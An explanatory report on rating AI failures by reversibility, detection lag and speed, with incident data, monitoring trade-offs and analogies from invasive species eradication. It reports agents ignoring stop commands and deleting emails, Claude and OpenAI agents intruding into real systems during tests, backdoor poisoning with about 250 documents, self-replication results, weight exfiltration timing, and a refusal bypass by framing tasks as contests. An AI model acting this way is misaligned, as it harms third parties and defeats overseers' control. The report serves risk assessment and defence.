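|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People saw the failure too late to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| People tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not undo the harm or obtain a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

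In one of the cases where stopping failed, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software delete emails from her inbox. It ignored her repeated commands to stop and had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. In one of the unrepaired cases, an agent testing what a booking system would let it do removed another person from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had never used the agent, so an undo button in its interface would not have helped them.

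In 42 of the 695 incidents (6%), the reports showed that repair had failed. The share of agent failures that are beyond repair could differ, because the collections have no field for whether an outcome could be undone, and many of the other 653 incidents may never have been repaired either. One incident can also appear in several rows, so adding the rows together counts some incidents more than once.

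The counts cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble. The collections depend on public reports, which favour severe failures, consumer products and English-language news. Failures that a company catches privately rarely appear. The reliance on public reports affects the count of 152 most, because an error that nobody has noticed cannot be reported.

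The search missed some cases as well. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 qualifying incidents are missing. None of the 23 needed a new type, which is some evidence that the categories are complete, but it doesn't show that the study's numbers are reliable.

The split by autonomy is more informative, though it still doesn't give a rate. Largely autonomous agents account for about a third of all the incidents but 54 of the 60 that people saw too late. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about frequency from this. They note that the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so newer products and different press coverage could explain part of the gap. Still, the direction of the gap makes sense, because if an agent carries out 20 steps before returning control, a person may not see the problem until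 after the last step.

### A procedure for rating a failure

A team can rate a failure before it happens in five steps.

1. Describe the failure in its setting. "The agent deletes the customer database" is too vague to rate, but "the agent deletes the customer database, and the only backup is in the same account" is specific enough. If parts of a failure have very different remedies, rate them separately. The clinic's cancelled appointments and its misdirected diagnoses are two failures, although one agent caused both.
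2. Rate reversibility. List everyone the failure could harm and the best remedy that someone has actually tested for each. The rating is high if the remedy restores what they had, partial if it leaves a loss that needs compensation or takes great effort to repair, and none if the main harm is permanent. Use the rating of the worst-off group.
3. Rate delay. Name the person who would notice, the sign they would notice and what they could do about it. The detection lag is short if it is less than a day, medium if it is days or weeks, and long if it is months or more. Use a bad but plausible case, because an average hides the failures that go unnoticed longest.
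4. Rate speed. Estimate how long the failure takes to do serious harm once harm begins. Minutes or less is fast, hours or days is moderate, and weeks or more is slow.
5. Record severity separately and keep all the ratings side by side. Do not add or multiply them.

The team chooses the cut-offs. A trading firm might call a ten-minute detection lag long, while a library might accept a week. It matters that the team sets them before it starts rating, so that nobody can move a boundary to get a convenient answer.

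Steps 2 and 3 will often expose a missing fact. If nobody can name the person who would notice a failure, the delay is long until someone can. The reversibility rating is a guess until someone has tried to restore the backup.

### Eight failures compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, and any of them could change in a different setting. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and can trigger later.

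| Failure | Reversibility | Delay | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to one reader | High: the reader can discard it before acting on it | Short if the reader checks it, long if it looks plausible | Slow: it misleads one person at a time |
| A deleted database with a recent, separate backup | High: staff can reload the backup and re-enter the latest work | Short: software that needs the data stops working | Fast: a deletion can take seconds |
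| A leaked private record | None: the recipient cannot unlearn it | Medium to long: nothing stops working | Fast: a single message completes the leak |
| Sexualised images of real people | None: a platform can remove posts but not saved copies | Short if the images are public, long if people share them privately | Fast: many users can each make an image in seconds |
| A flawed model update | Partial: the developer can bring back the old model, but users have already acted on the new one's output | Medium: the fault may show only as a pattern across many conversations | Moderate: it reaches many users at once, but each error may be small |
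| A hidden backdoor | Partial: a clean model can replace the bad one, but what it did may be permanent | Long: the model behaves normally until someone triggers it | Slow at first, then fast once triggered |
| A stolen or self-copying model | None: the owner cannot recall copies that others hold | Medium to long: copying leaves the original in place | Fast: each copy can produce more copies |
| Slow dependence on AI | Partial: people can relearn skills, but it may take years | Long: work goes well while ability fades | Slow: the loss builds up over months or years |

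The row on images comes from a real case. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, which made the detection lag short but also caused the harm. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. It later announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. These steps were containment and could not retrieve the pictures that other users had already saved.

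Two incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection show why a leaked record rates poorly in every column. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the firm's system logged it only after the data had left. In another case, Microsoft's assistant Copilot could still return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private to contain the exposure, because it was using saved copies.

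### Which combinations are worst

The most dangerous failures are permanent, hidden and fast. Of the eight, a stolen or self-copying model comes closest to being all three, because copies may be spreading before the owner knows that one exists, and the owner can't get them back after finding out. A backdoor can be almost as bad. It may go unnoticed for a year and then do its damage in a minute, so a long quiet period doesn't mean there will be much time to respond.

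When a failure is permanent and fast but visible, as with the Grok images, detection comes too late for the first victims but can still reduce the number of later ones. Effort should therefore go into preventing the harmful action and limiting how many times a system can repeat it, rather than into better repair tools, which would add little.

When people could in theory reverse a hidden failure, the danger is that the remedy expires before anyone looks for it. Suppose an update corrupts a few records a day and staff notice after 60 days. If the company keeps its backups for 30 days, every backup contains corrupted records, and a failure that would have been easy to repair in the first month has become permanent. The company needs to keep backups for longer than a failure could plausibly go unnoticed, or detect failures sooner.

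Delay and speed can also produce the same amount of damage by opposite routes. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, then

**total damage = damage speed × (detection lag + response time)**

An agent that spoils 10 records a day for 90 days spoils 900 records, as does one that spoils 10 records a second for 90 seconds. A weekly audit would help only with the first agent, cutting its total to about 70 if staff stopped it on the day they found the fault. A limit of 10 edits a minute would help only with the second, cutting its total to 15. The team could not tell which measure to choose from a rating that gave only the total. The formula also understates failures that speed up, such as a model that copies itself.

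Slow dependence has the mildest speed rating but is still a serious failure. People have many chances to correct it, but correction is never urgent at any particular time, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to do it. Slow dependence can also contribute to sudden, permanent harm. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months before the crash that killed him. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time despite repeated warnings.

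### Where raters could disagree

Much of the disagreement between raters will come from whose harm they have in mind. An executive at X could fairly call the Grok case recoverable because the company could restrict the feature and carry on, but it isn't recoverable for a woman whose altered photograph is on strangers' phones. Under the rule of rating by the worst-off group, her harm determines the rating. However, a rater who looks hard enough can find somebody permanently harmed by almost any failure, and a list in which everything has the lowest rating is useless. A team can limit this problem by counting only harms that are plausible in the setting it has described.

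Even a wrong answer can do permanent harm. In one incident in the Wang and colleagues collection, a chatbot persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. A rater who thinks of trivia questions and one who thinks of vulnerable users will disagree about the first row of the table. Both ratings are reasonable, so it is better to split the row by setting than to average them.

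The stolen or self-copying model could also deserve a better rating in some circumstances. The companies that own the computers it runs on can switch them off if they can find it, so someone who thinks mainly of running copies might rate reversibility as partial, at least while those copies are few and easy to trace. But a stolen copy can stay on a disk for years without running. Raters may disagree about when to start measuring the backdoor's lag. It is long if measured from the day someone planted the backdoor, but could be short if measured from the first harmful use. The earlier date is better, because a team that finds the backdoor before anyone triggers it can remove it before it does any harm.

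Dependence is the hardest to rate, partly because people disagree about whether it is a failure. Few people, for example, regret losing the ability to do long division by hand. A reasonable test is whether anyone would need the lost skill if the AI system failed or its owner withdrew it. By that test, dependence is a failure in a hospital whose doctors can no longer read scans without AI, but probably not in an office whose staff have forgotten how to format a spreadsheet.

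These disputes will probably be most common over the types of failure that coders agreed on least in Wang and colleagues' study. Of the 12 types, agreement scores were lowest for whether an agent's behaviour had drifted over time (0.74), whether repair had failed (0.79), whether an error had gone undetected (0.80) and whether users had become dependent (0.81). The coders agreed much more on whether people had seen a failure too late to stop it (0.91). They were trained, shared definitions and judged events that had already happened, so a team predicting its own failures will probably agree less. Two people can rate each failure separately and then compare ratings. Where they differ, the team should plan on the worse rating until a test, such as a trial restore or a planted error that staff have to find, shows that the better one is right.

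## Finding out in time that something is wrong

A planted error shows a team how long its detection lag is, but not which step causes the delay. First, a fault has to produce a signal, such as an error message or a complaint. Then someone has to see the signal and believe that it points to a real problem. Finally, the news has to reach a person who can act.

**detection lag = time until a signal exists + time until someone sees it + time until someone believes it + time until it reaches someone who can act**

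Suppose the clinic's agent sends one test result a day to the wrong patient, and only the clinic's IT supplier can switch it off. The first email goes out on a Monday. A recipient complains on Wednesday, and the receptionist opens the complaint on Friday. She takes it for a one-off typing error until two more arrive the following Tuesday. She then messages the supplier, who reads the message on Thursday, 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 10 days after the first email. An alert for new complaints would have saved at most the two days before she opened the first one.

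### Faults that produce no signal

Software usually raises an error when it cannot do what a user asks, but a missing restriction causes no error. Lovable, a company whose AI agent builds web applications from written descriptions, had this problem in 2025. Many of its customers' applications stored their data with an outside service that uses access rules to determine which records each visitor can read. Without those rules, an application works normally for its owner, but a stranger can read everyone's records.

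In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes altering a request to one Lovable-built site on 20 March 2025 and receiving its whole table of users. A scan of the home pages of 1,645 projects, completed the next day, found 170 (10.3%) with missing or inadequate access rules. These were separate gaps in separate applications, and they exposed phone numbers, payment details and the keys to other services. Nobody knows how long the data had been exposed, because the scan could not show when each gap had opened.

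Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at another company found the same weakness independently in April. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public list of software flaws, rates it critical. The entry also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own application's data. Even if that settles who is liable, customers who do not understand access rules are unlikely to notice that one is missing.

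Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to measure how common such silent failures are. The study counts a failure as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people found it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Of 36 incidents drawn from court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems, academic papers and the press, 19 (53%) were silent. That figure excludes another 14 incidents, which are composites that Bajaj constructed.

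The 53% is a weak estimate. Five of the 19 silent incidents belong to a class that Bajaj defines as a breakdown of the measuring system, so they are silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Elsewhere the paper defines silent failures as those found "weeks to months later", but if more than half the incidents had taken that long to find, the median time to detection would be weeks, and it was 72 hours. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second engineer checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure.

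Like other collections of public incidents, the sample leaves out failures that nobody has noticed and most of those that companies catch quickly, so it could understate or overstate how common silent failures are. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software rather than AI. The study supports the claim that silent failures are common among publicly known ones, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate for companies to use in planning.

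Routine measurements can all miss a fault, as they did in one of Bajaj's cases. An error in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, caused it to miscalculate part of the training update under one setting. The usual measures of progress kept improving, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

### Records that nobody reads

Sometimes the evidence of a failure exists from the start, but nobody looks at it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. By 30 July Anthropic had found and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. TechSpot's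 *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the three incidents involved six of them.

The review missed some transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth intrusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) dates it to January, so the record had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised its significance. In all four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. People who think a test has no internet access have little reason to search its records for real victims.

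OpenAI found another old intrusion in the same way. One of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and the company discovered this in August, in a review after the Hugging Face incident. At both companies, people checked records of earlier accidents because they had learned of a new one. Searching those records regularly would make the delay in finding accidents depend less on luck.

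### Complaints that nobody believes

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes justified complaints that the company could not distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. On 5 August 2025 a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and users complained that month. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. On 29 August a routine change in how the servers shared traffic made the first fault worse. At its peak two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

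Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. The company removed the bug that produced stray characters, such as a Thai word in an English answer, after eight days. Such errors are harder to dismiss than a vague sense that the model has got worse, but the investigation was also under way by then.

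Palmer writes that Lovable rejected his public report in March 2025. In April the company released a security scanner, but it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule worked. On 24 May he could still read data from the original site without logging in, and could add a record marked as paid. A weak check like this can delay the discovery of a problem, because a clean result gives people a reason to disbelieve the next complaint.

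Disbelief can last for years when the people who would have to act benefit from the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a simple automated calculation to look for overpaid welfare, spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have been earning while claiming, and had to prove otherwise. A royal commission reported in 2023 that warnings about the scheme had long gone unheeded. Government lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014, and complaints were national news by January 2017. That March, a tribunal member ruled that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis.

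The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, almost three years after the complaints became news, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million. Officials already had the complaints, so another monitor would have made little difference. It could have helped to set a rule in advance that a certain number of similar complaints triggers an investigation by someone with no stake in the scheme's savings.

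### Warnings that travel slowly

The agency that had run Robodebt, since renamed Services Australia, also ran the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
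| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it took at least 84 days to find out about the flaw. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Anyone else who found the same flaw during that time could have tried to do more.

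OpenAI took about four weeks to send the email after documenting the breach, and the badly chosen inbox added about a day and a half. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response. A short early warning would have been better, because the agency had to verify the flaw for itself anyway.

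Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the country's privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them (71%), the agency reported the breach at least 50 days after learning of it. A legal reporting deadline can shorten such delays, but not the time it takes to discover a problem.

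### Failures made to stay hidden

A backdoor, unlike the faults described so far, is designed to escape notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an attacker would need to plant to create one. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

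About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally without it, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poison made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Someone who read a random million tokens (word fragments) of that text, roughly ten novels' worth, would have had about one chance in a thousand of coming across a poisoned document.

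The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, easily noticed once it appeared, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a subtler behaviour, or that the planted behaviour would survive a company's later safety training. The researchers also knew the trigger, whereas a defender would have to guess it. If the defender cannot guess it, the attacker decides how long the failure stays hidden, so controlling who can add training data is safer than relying on spotting the result.

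Models without a backdoor are also becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. A monitor that worked well on one model may miss more on its successor, so teams should repeat their planted-error tests whenever they change models.

### What each remedy catches

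Failures that do their damage in seconds need checks that run while the agent works. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. An agent needs more monitoring when its actions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse, and when its design allows it to do more. An agent that summarises documents with a fixed set of tools needs little monitoring, while one that transfers money, chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs checks before and during each action and across the whole series of steps.

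The framework counts every deletion as irreversible, which is stricter than the R0 to R4 classes, where a deletion with a confirmed backup can count as restorable. Real-time checks can miss flaws that have not yet affected behaviour. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would probably have missed the gaps in Lovable's applications, since an application with a missing rule behaves normally until a stranger exploits the gap.

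Teams can find gradual decline and faulty updates more easily by comparing the current version with a known-good one. They send the same inputs to both and investigate when the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed tests that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Testing only at release would not have been enough, because one of the bugs was missed in tests before release and then grew much worse after a change to the servers. Engineers also confirmed a compiler bug by running the same code on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. A comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, such as a backdoor planted before the older one was saved.

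User reports can catch problems that no tester thought to look for. Anthropic says that reports of specific changes users had noticed helped it isolate the three bugs. But users can report only what they can see. A patient doesn't know that their diagnosis went to a stranger, and the people whose records were exposed in Lovable's applications didn't know either. Reports are more useful if staff can match them to a dated list of recent changes to the system. Anthropic had no clear way to do this when complaints rose on 29 August.

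Outside auditors can find problems that insiders have overlooked or would rather not see. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security challenge and reported in August 2026 that the model had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the actions affected real people and organisations. So auditors need to contain the models they test. They also need honest information from the people they investigate. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not stop it, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled that investigation.

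### The cost of false alarms

All of these remedies produce false alarms, and when real failures are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate monitor can be false. The earlier example of a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day shows why. Over 100 days they make 1,000,000 calls, of which 8,000 (0.8%) are irreversible, and 80 of those are mistakes. Suppose the company's monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, so it catches 83% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls. Suppose also that staff spend five minutes on each alarm.

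| | Monitor every call | Monitor only irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 66 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| False alarms | about 4,000 | about 32 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.6% | about two-thirds |
| Staff time over 100 days | about 340 hours | about 8 hours |

Both columns use the same monitor and catch the same irreversible mistakes. They differ because of the base rate, the share of monitored calls that are mistakes, which is 1 in 12,500 across all calls and 1 in 100 among the irreversible ones. Staff who find that 98 alarms in 100 are false will reasonably start to doubt the next one, so a monitor that raises alarms sooner can also make staff take longer to believe them.

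Anthropic had the same problem on a much larger scale in its wider search for intrusions. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 230 days a year, would have needed about 83 years to finish. Claude read them instead, and Anthropic reports that Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A first filter that takes little compute, followed by a more careful reader, makes such a search practical, but the reader can't catch incidents that the filter misses.

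Monitoring only irreversible calls leaves a similar gap. It would miss the repeated wrong edit to 40,000 customer files, because each edit is reversible. The company could close much of that gap by having someone read a random sample of the unmonitored calls each week. Reading 50 calls at five minutes each would take about four hours.

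## Failures that spread by copying, and what invasive species show

A weekly sample of 50 calls can catch an agent that repeats a mistake at a steady pace, but it is much less useful against a failure that copies itself. If a program copies itself to one new computer a day and every copy does the same, there are 8 copies after three days and about 1,000 after ten. A team that could have switched off 8 copies in an afternoon may never catch up once there are 1,000. The failure therefore has a point of no return even if no single copy does anything irreversible.

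Ecologists have long records of the same problem. Plants and animals that people carry to new regions also multiply, and governments have spent decades trying to remove them.

### Slow starts

Managers of invasive species often plot an invasion as an S-shaped curve of infested area over time. Before the species arrives, they can keep it out. While it occupies only a few places, they can eradicate it by removing every individual. Once it has spread further, they can only hold it within a boundary, and near the top of the curve they can only protect particular places, year after year.

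Some species stay rare for a long time before they start to spread. Ecologists call this period the lag phase. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) used dated specimens from plant collections to look for lags in 5,711 cases of a foreign plant establishing itself in one of nine regions. It found lags in 35% of cases, averaging 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple, which botanists first recorded in the United Kingdom in 1613. According to UC Davis, velvetleaf, now a threat to corn and soybean crops, can stay dormant for 50 years before it spreads.

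A manager can't count on a lag before a plant spreads, since most of the cases had none. Knowing the species doesn't reliably predict a lag either, since 58% of the 1,292 species that had settled in more than one region showed a lag in some regions but not in others. Most plants with a lag grew in a different climate after it ended, so some may have spread only once they reached a place that suited them. Changes in where botanists collected specimens could produce the same pattern.

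A lag phase differs from a detection lag. Botanists had already recorded these plants, but nobody could tell which would become a problem. Damage may not be much of an early warning either. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* models five introduced mammals in Japan. For three of them, including the small Indian mongoose, costs stay minimal until the population passes a certain density and then rise steeply, so anyone who waits for damage before acting will face a large population.

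### Eradication works best on small infestations

The clearest evidence on infestation size comes from California, which tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species between 1972 and 2000. The ecologists Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed these attempts in a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002). The state counted a weed as eradicated after three consecutive years without a plant.

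| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, still under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that professionals can usually eradicate an infestation smaller than a hectare but, with realistic resources, are very unlikely to eradicate one larger than 1,000 hectares. At their rough cost of $96 an hour, successful eradications in the smallest size group cost about $6,000 on average. The four largest projects had cost an average of about $4.1 million each, and none had finished.

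The three successes above 100 hectares are less exceptional than they look, because the table gives the whole area that crews had to search. In each case, the plants were few and widely spaced, and the weeds that crews treated covered less than one hectare.

The numbers are small, and a project still under treatment has not necessarily failed. The 1,000-hectare limit is not fixed, either. In Australia, crews cleared the weed kochia from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow, across 3,277 hectares, with about 15,500 hours of work. But *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* notes that weed eradication is "often prescribed but seldom achieved", and that few assessments cover every programme one agency has attempted. Selected case studies could easily make eradication look more achievable than it is.

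Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested the usual assumptions on 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. They found no relation between reaction time and success, but still advise acting while an infestation is small. The finding and the advice are compatible because the size of the population when removal starts matters more than the time that has passed. A slow-growing pest may still be confined to one field after five years, while a fast-growing one can outgrow a response that starts within months.

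### What delay costs

*Managing biological invasions* (2022) estimates the cost of delay in managing *Aedes* mosquitoes, some of which carry dengue. Waiting 55 years to begin added about $4.57 billion in costs. If management had begun seven years earlier, the added cost would have been less than 1% of the maximum loss of $32.31 billion, or under about $0.32 billion. In this model, the last seven years of delay therefore account for more than $4 billion of the added cost. A government that judged the risk by its losses so far would have seen no reason to hurry until it was nearly too late to save money.

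Long delays in managing invasive species are common. The European Commission's *Expenditure preventing biological invasions far below environmental damage costs* (2022) summarises a study of a worldwide database of the costs of biological invasions. On average, 10.7 years passed between the first recorded damage by a species in a place and the first recorded attempt to manage it. The researchers estimate that these delays led to more than $1 trillion in avoidable damage, though they acknowledge that the database is incomplete.

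People may also disagree about whether to act, because drastic measures are hardest to justify while a problem is small. In Italy, animal ethicists prevented the eradication of a new population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout expect later efforts to control the squirrels to kill many more of them than the eradication would have.

### The size at which removal starts to lose

Veitch and Clout list five standard conditions for eradicating a population. Managers must plan properly, commit to finishing, put every individual at risk, remove individuals faster than they reproduce, and prevent the species from coming back. The requirement to outpace reproduction creates a deadline.

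Suppose N copies of something grow at a rate r per day, and responders can remove at most C copies per day. Then

**daily change in the number of copies = rN − C**

The number falls only while rN is smaller than C. Removal therefore starts to lose once the number of copies passes a threshold:

**N\* = C ÷ r**

Copies that double every day have a growth rate of about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). If responders can remove 100 a day, the threshold is 100 ÷ 0.693, or about 144 copies. A single copy reaches that number after 7.2 doublings, so the detection lag and response time together must come to less than 7.2 days. The same calculation gives very different deadlines when the doubling time or the removal capacity changes:

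| Doubling time | Removals per day | Threshold (copies) | Time to reach it from one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | 289 | 16.3 days |
| 1 day | 100 | 144 | 7.2 days |
| 12 hours | 100 | 72 | 3.1 days |
| 1 hour | 100 | 6 | 2.6 hours |
| 1 day | 200 | 289 | 8.2 days |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1,443 | 10.5 days |

Doubling the removal team gives responders only one more doubling time, which here is one day, and a team ten times as large gives them little more than three days. Halving the growth rate more than doubles the time available, so if responders can slow the copying, they should usually do that first and recruit more people afterwards.

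The work also becomes much harder just before the threshold. With daily doubling and 100 removals a day, a team that starts on day 6 faces 64 copies and clears them in about 20 hours. If it starts on day 7, it faces 128 and needs more than three days. If it starts on day 8, it faces 256, and the copies multiply faster than the team can remove them.

The model assumes that responders can find every copy. If they miss one, the 7.2 days start again. The model also leaves out limits on growth, since a weed runs out of suitable ground and a program runs out of suitable computers. Removal capacity can also improve. By 2002, New Zealand was removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the islands it had first cleared about 40 years earlier. Responders may therefore become able to remove a population after it has passed the threshold, but they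 can't rely on that during an emergency.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

The threshold is zero for an open-weight model because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters, or weights. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can take down the official download and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the old file from other people's disks. The point of no return is therefore the first download by someone who will not give the file up.

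A corrected version of an open-weight model helps users who want the correction, but it doesn't stop anyone from keeping the flaw or creating one. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people can remove an open-weight model's safety training by training it further. The permanence of downloaded copies also has a benefit, because a hospital that has built its work around a downloaded model does not lose it when the developer closes. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw access, which is what makes staged access possible.

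An open-weight model can also have something like a lag phase. Its file never changes, but the tools around it improve and the chips that run it get cheaper. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small open-weight model, given a simple harness (the software that lets a model use tools) and direct access to the target machine, copied itself in 70% of attempts. A model that passes every safety test on its release date could become dangerous two years later, when nobody can take it back. Developers need to leave a safety margin for this, but they can't know how large it should be.

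The owner of stolen weights cannot recall them either. Even if the police seized the thief's computers, nobody could prove that no other copy existed. A theft therefore has to be stopped before the first full copy has left. One open-weight model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, it would leave a company's network in about 16 minutes. If the company capped outgoing data from the machine storing the weights at one gigabyte an hour, the transfer would take about five days, which is long enough for a person to notice it and respond. The cap would have to cover every network route out, and it would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

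### Instructions that spread between agents

Malicious instructions can spread between AI applications without any model moving. Many applications look up stored documents or messages and add them to the text that a model reads. Air and colleagues recount that in 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a malicious text that spread by itself from one such application to another, as a computer worm does.

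Such a text needs no special hardware, because every victim is already running a model. It could spread very fast between any assistants that read each other's messages. But a company that runs an assistant for a million customers can add a filter for all of them at once, and so remove the text far faster than a weed crew could clear an invasive plant.

Stored copies make these failures hard to eradicate. On Seal Island, off Western Australia, volunteers removed 10,000 plants of an invasive tree mallow in September 1998. Nine months later they removed another 8,000, and they were still removing plants in August 2000 because the soil held a vast supply of seed. They reduced the plant's cover by 70% but could not eradicate it. Similarly, an infected message in an old mailbox could restart an outbreak when an assistant next retrieves it. Responders would have to stop the active spread and search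 the stored messages, or leave the filter in place permanently.

### Models that copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing resources and setting itself up on them, but not the whole sequence in one run. In 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than half the tasks when given ten attempts at each. The institute reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that it saw no model try to copy itself unprompted.

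Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested the whole sequence in 2026. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Only the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs and installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model giving the attack | Model copied | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
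|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Refusals made a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 requests, but the researchers found that describing the task as a contest or a safety test could get around its refusals. Stronger models have since replaced the best ones in the table and would probably do better on the same test.

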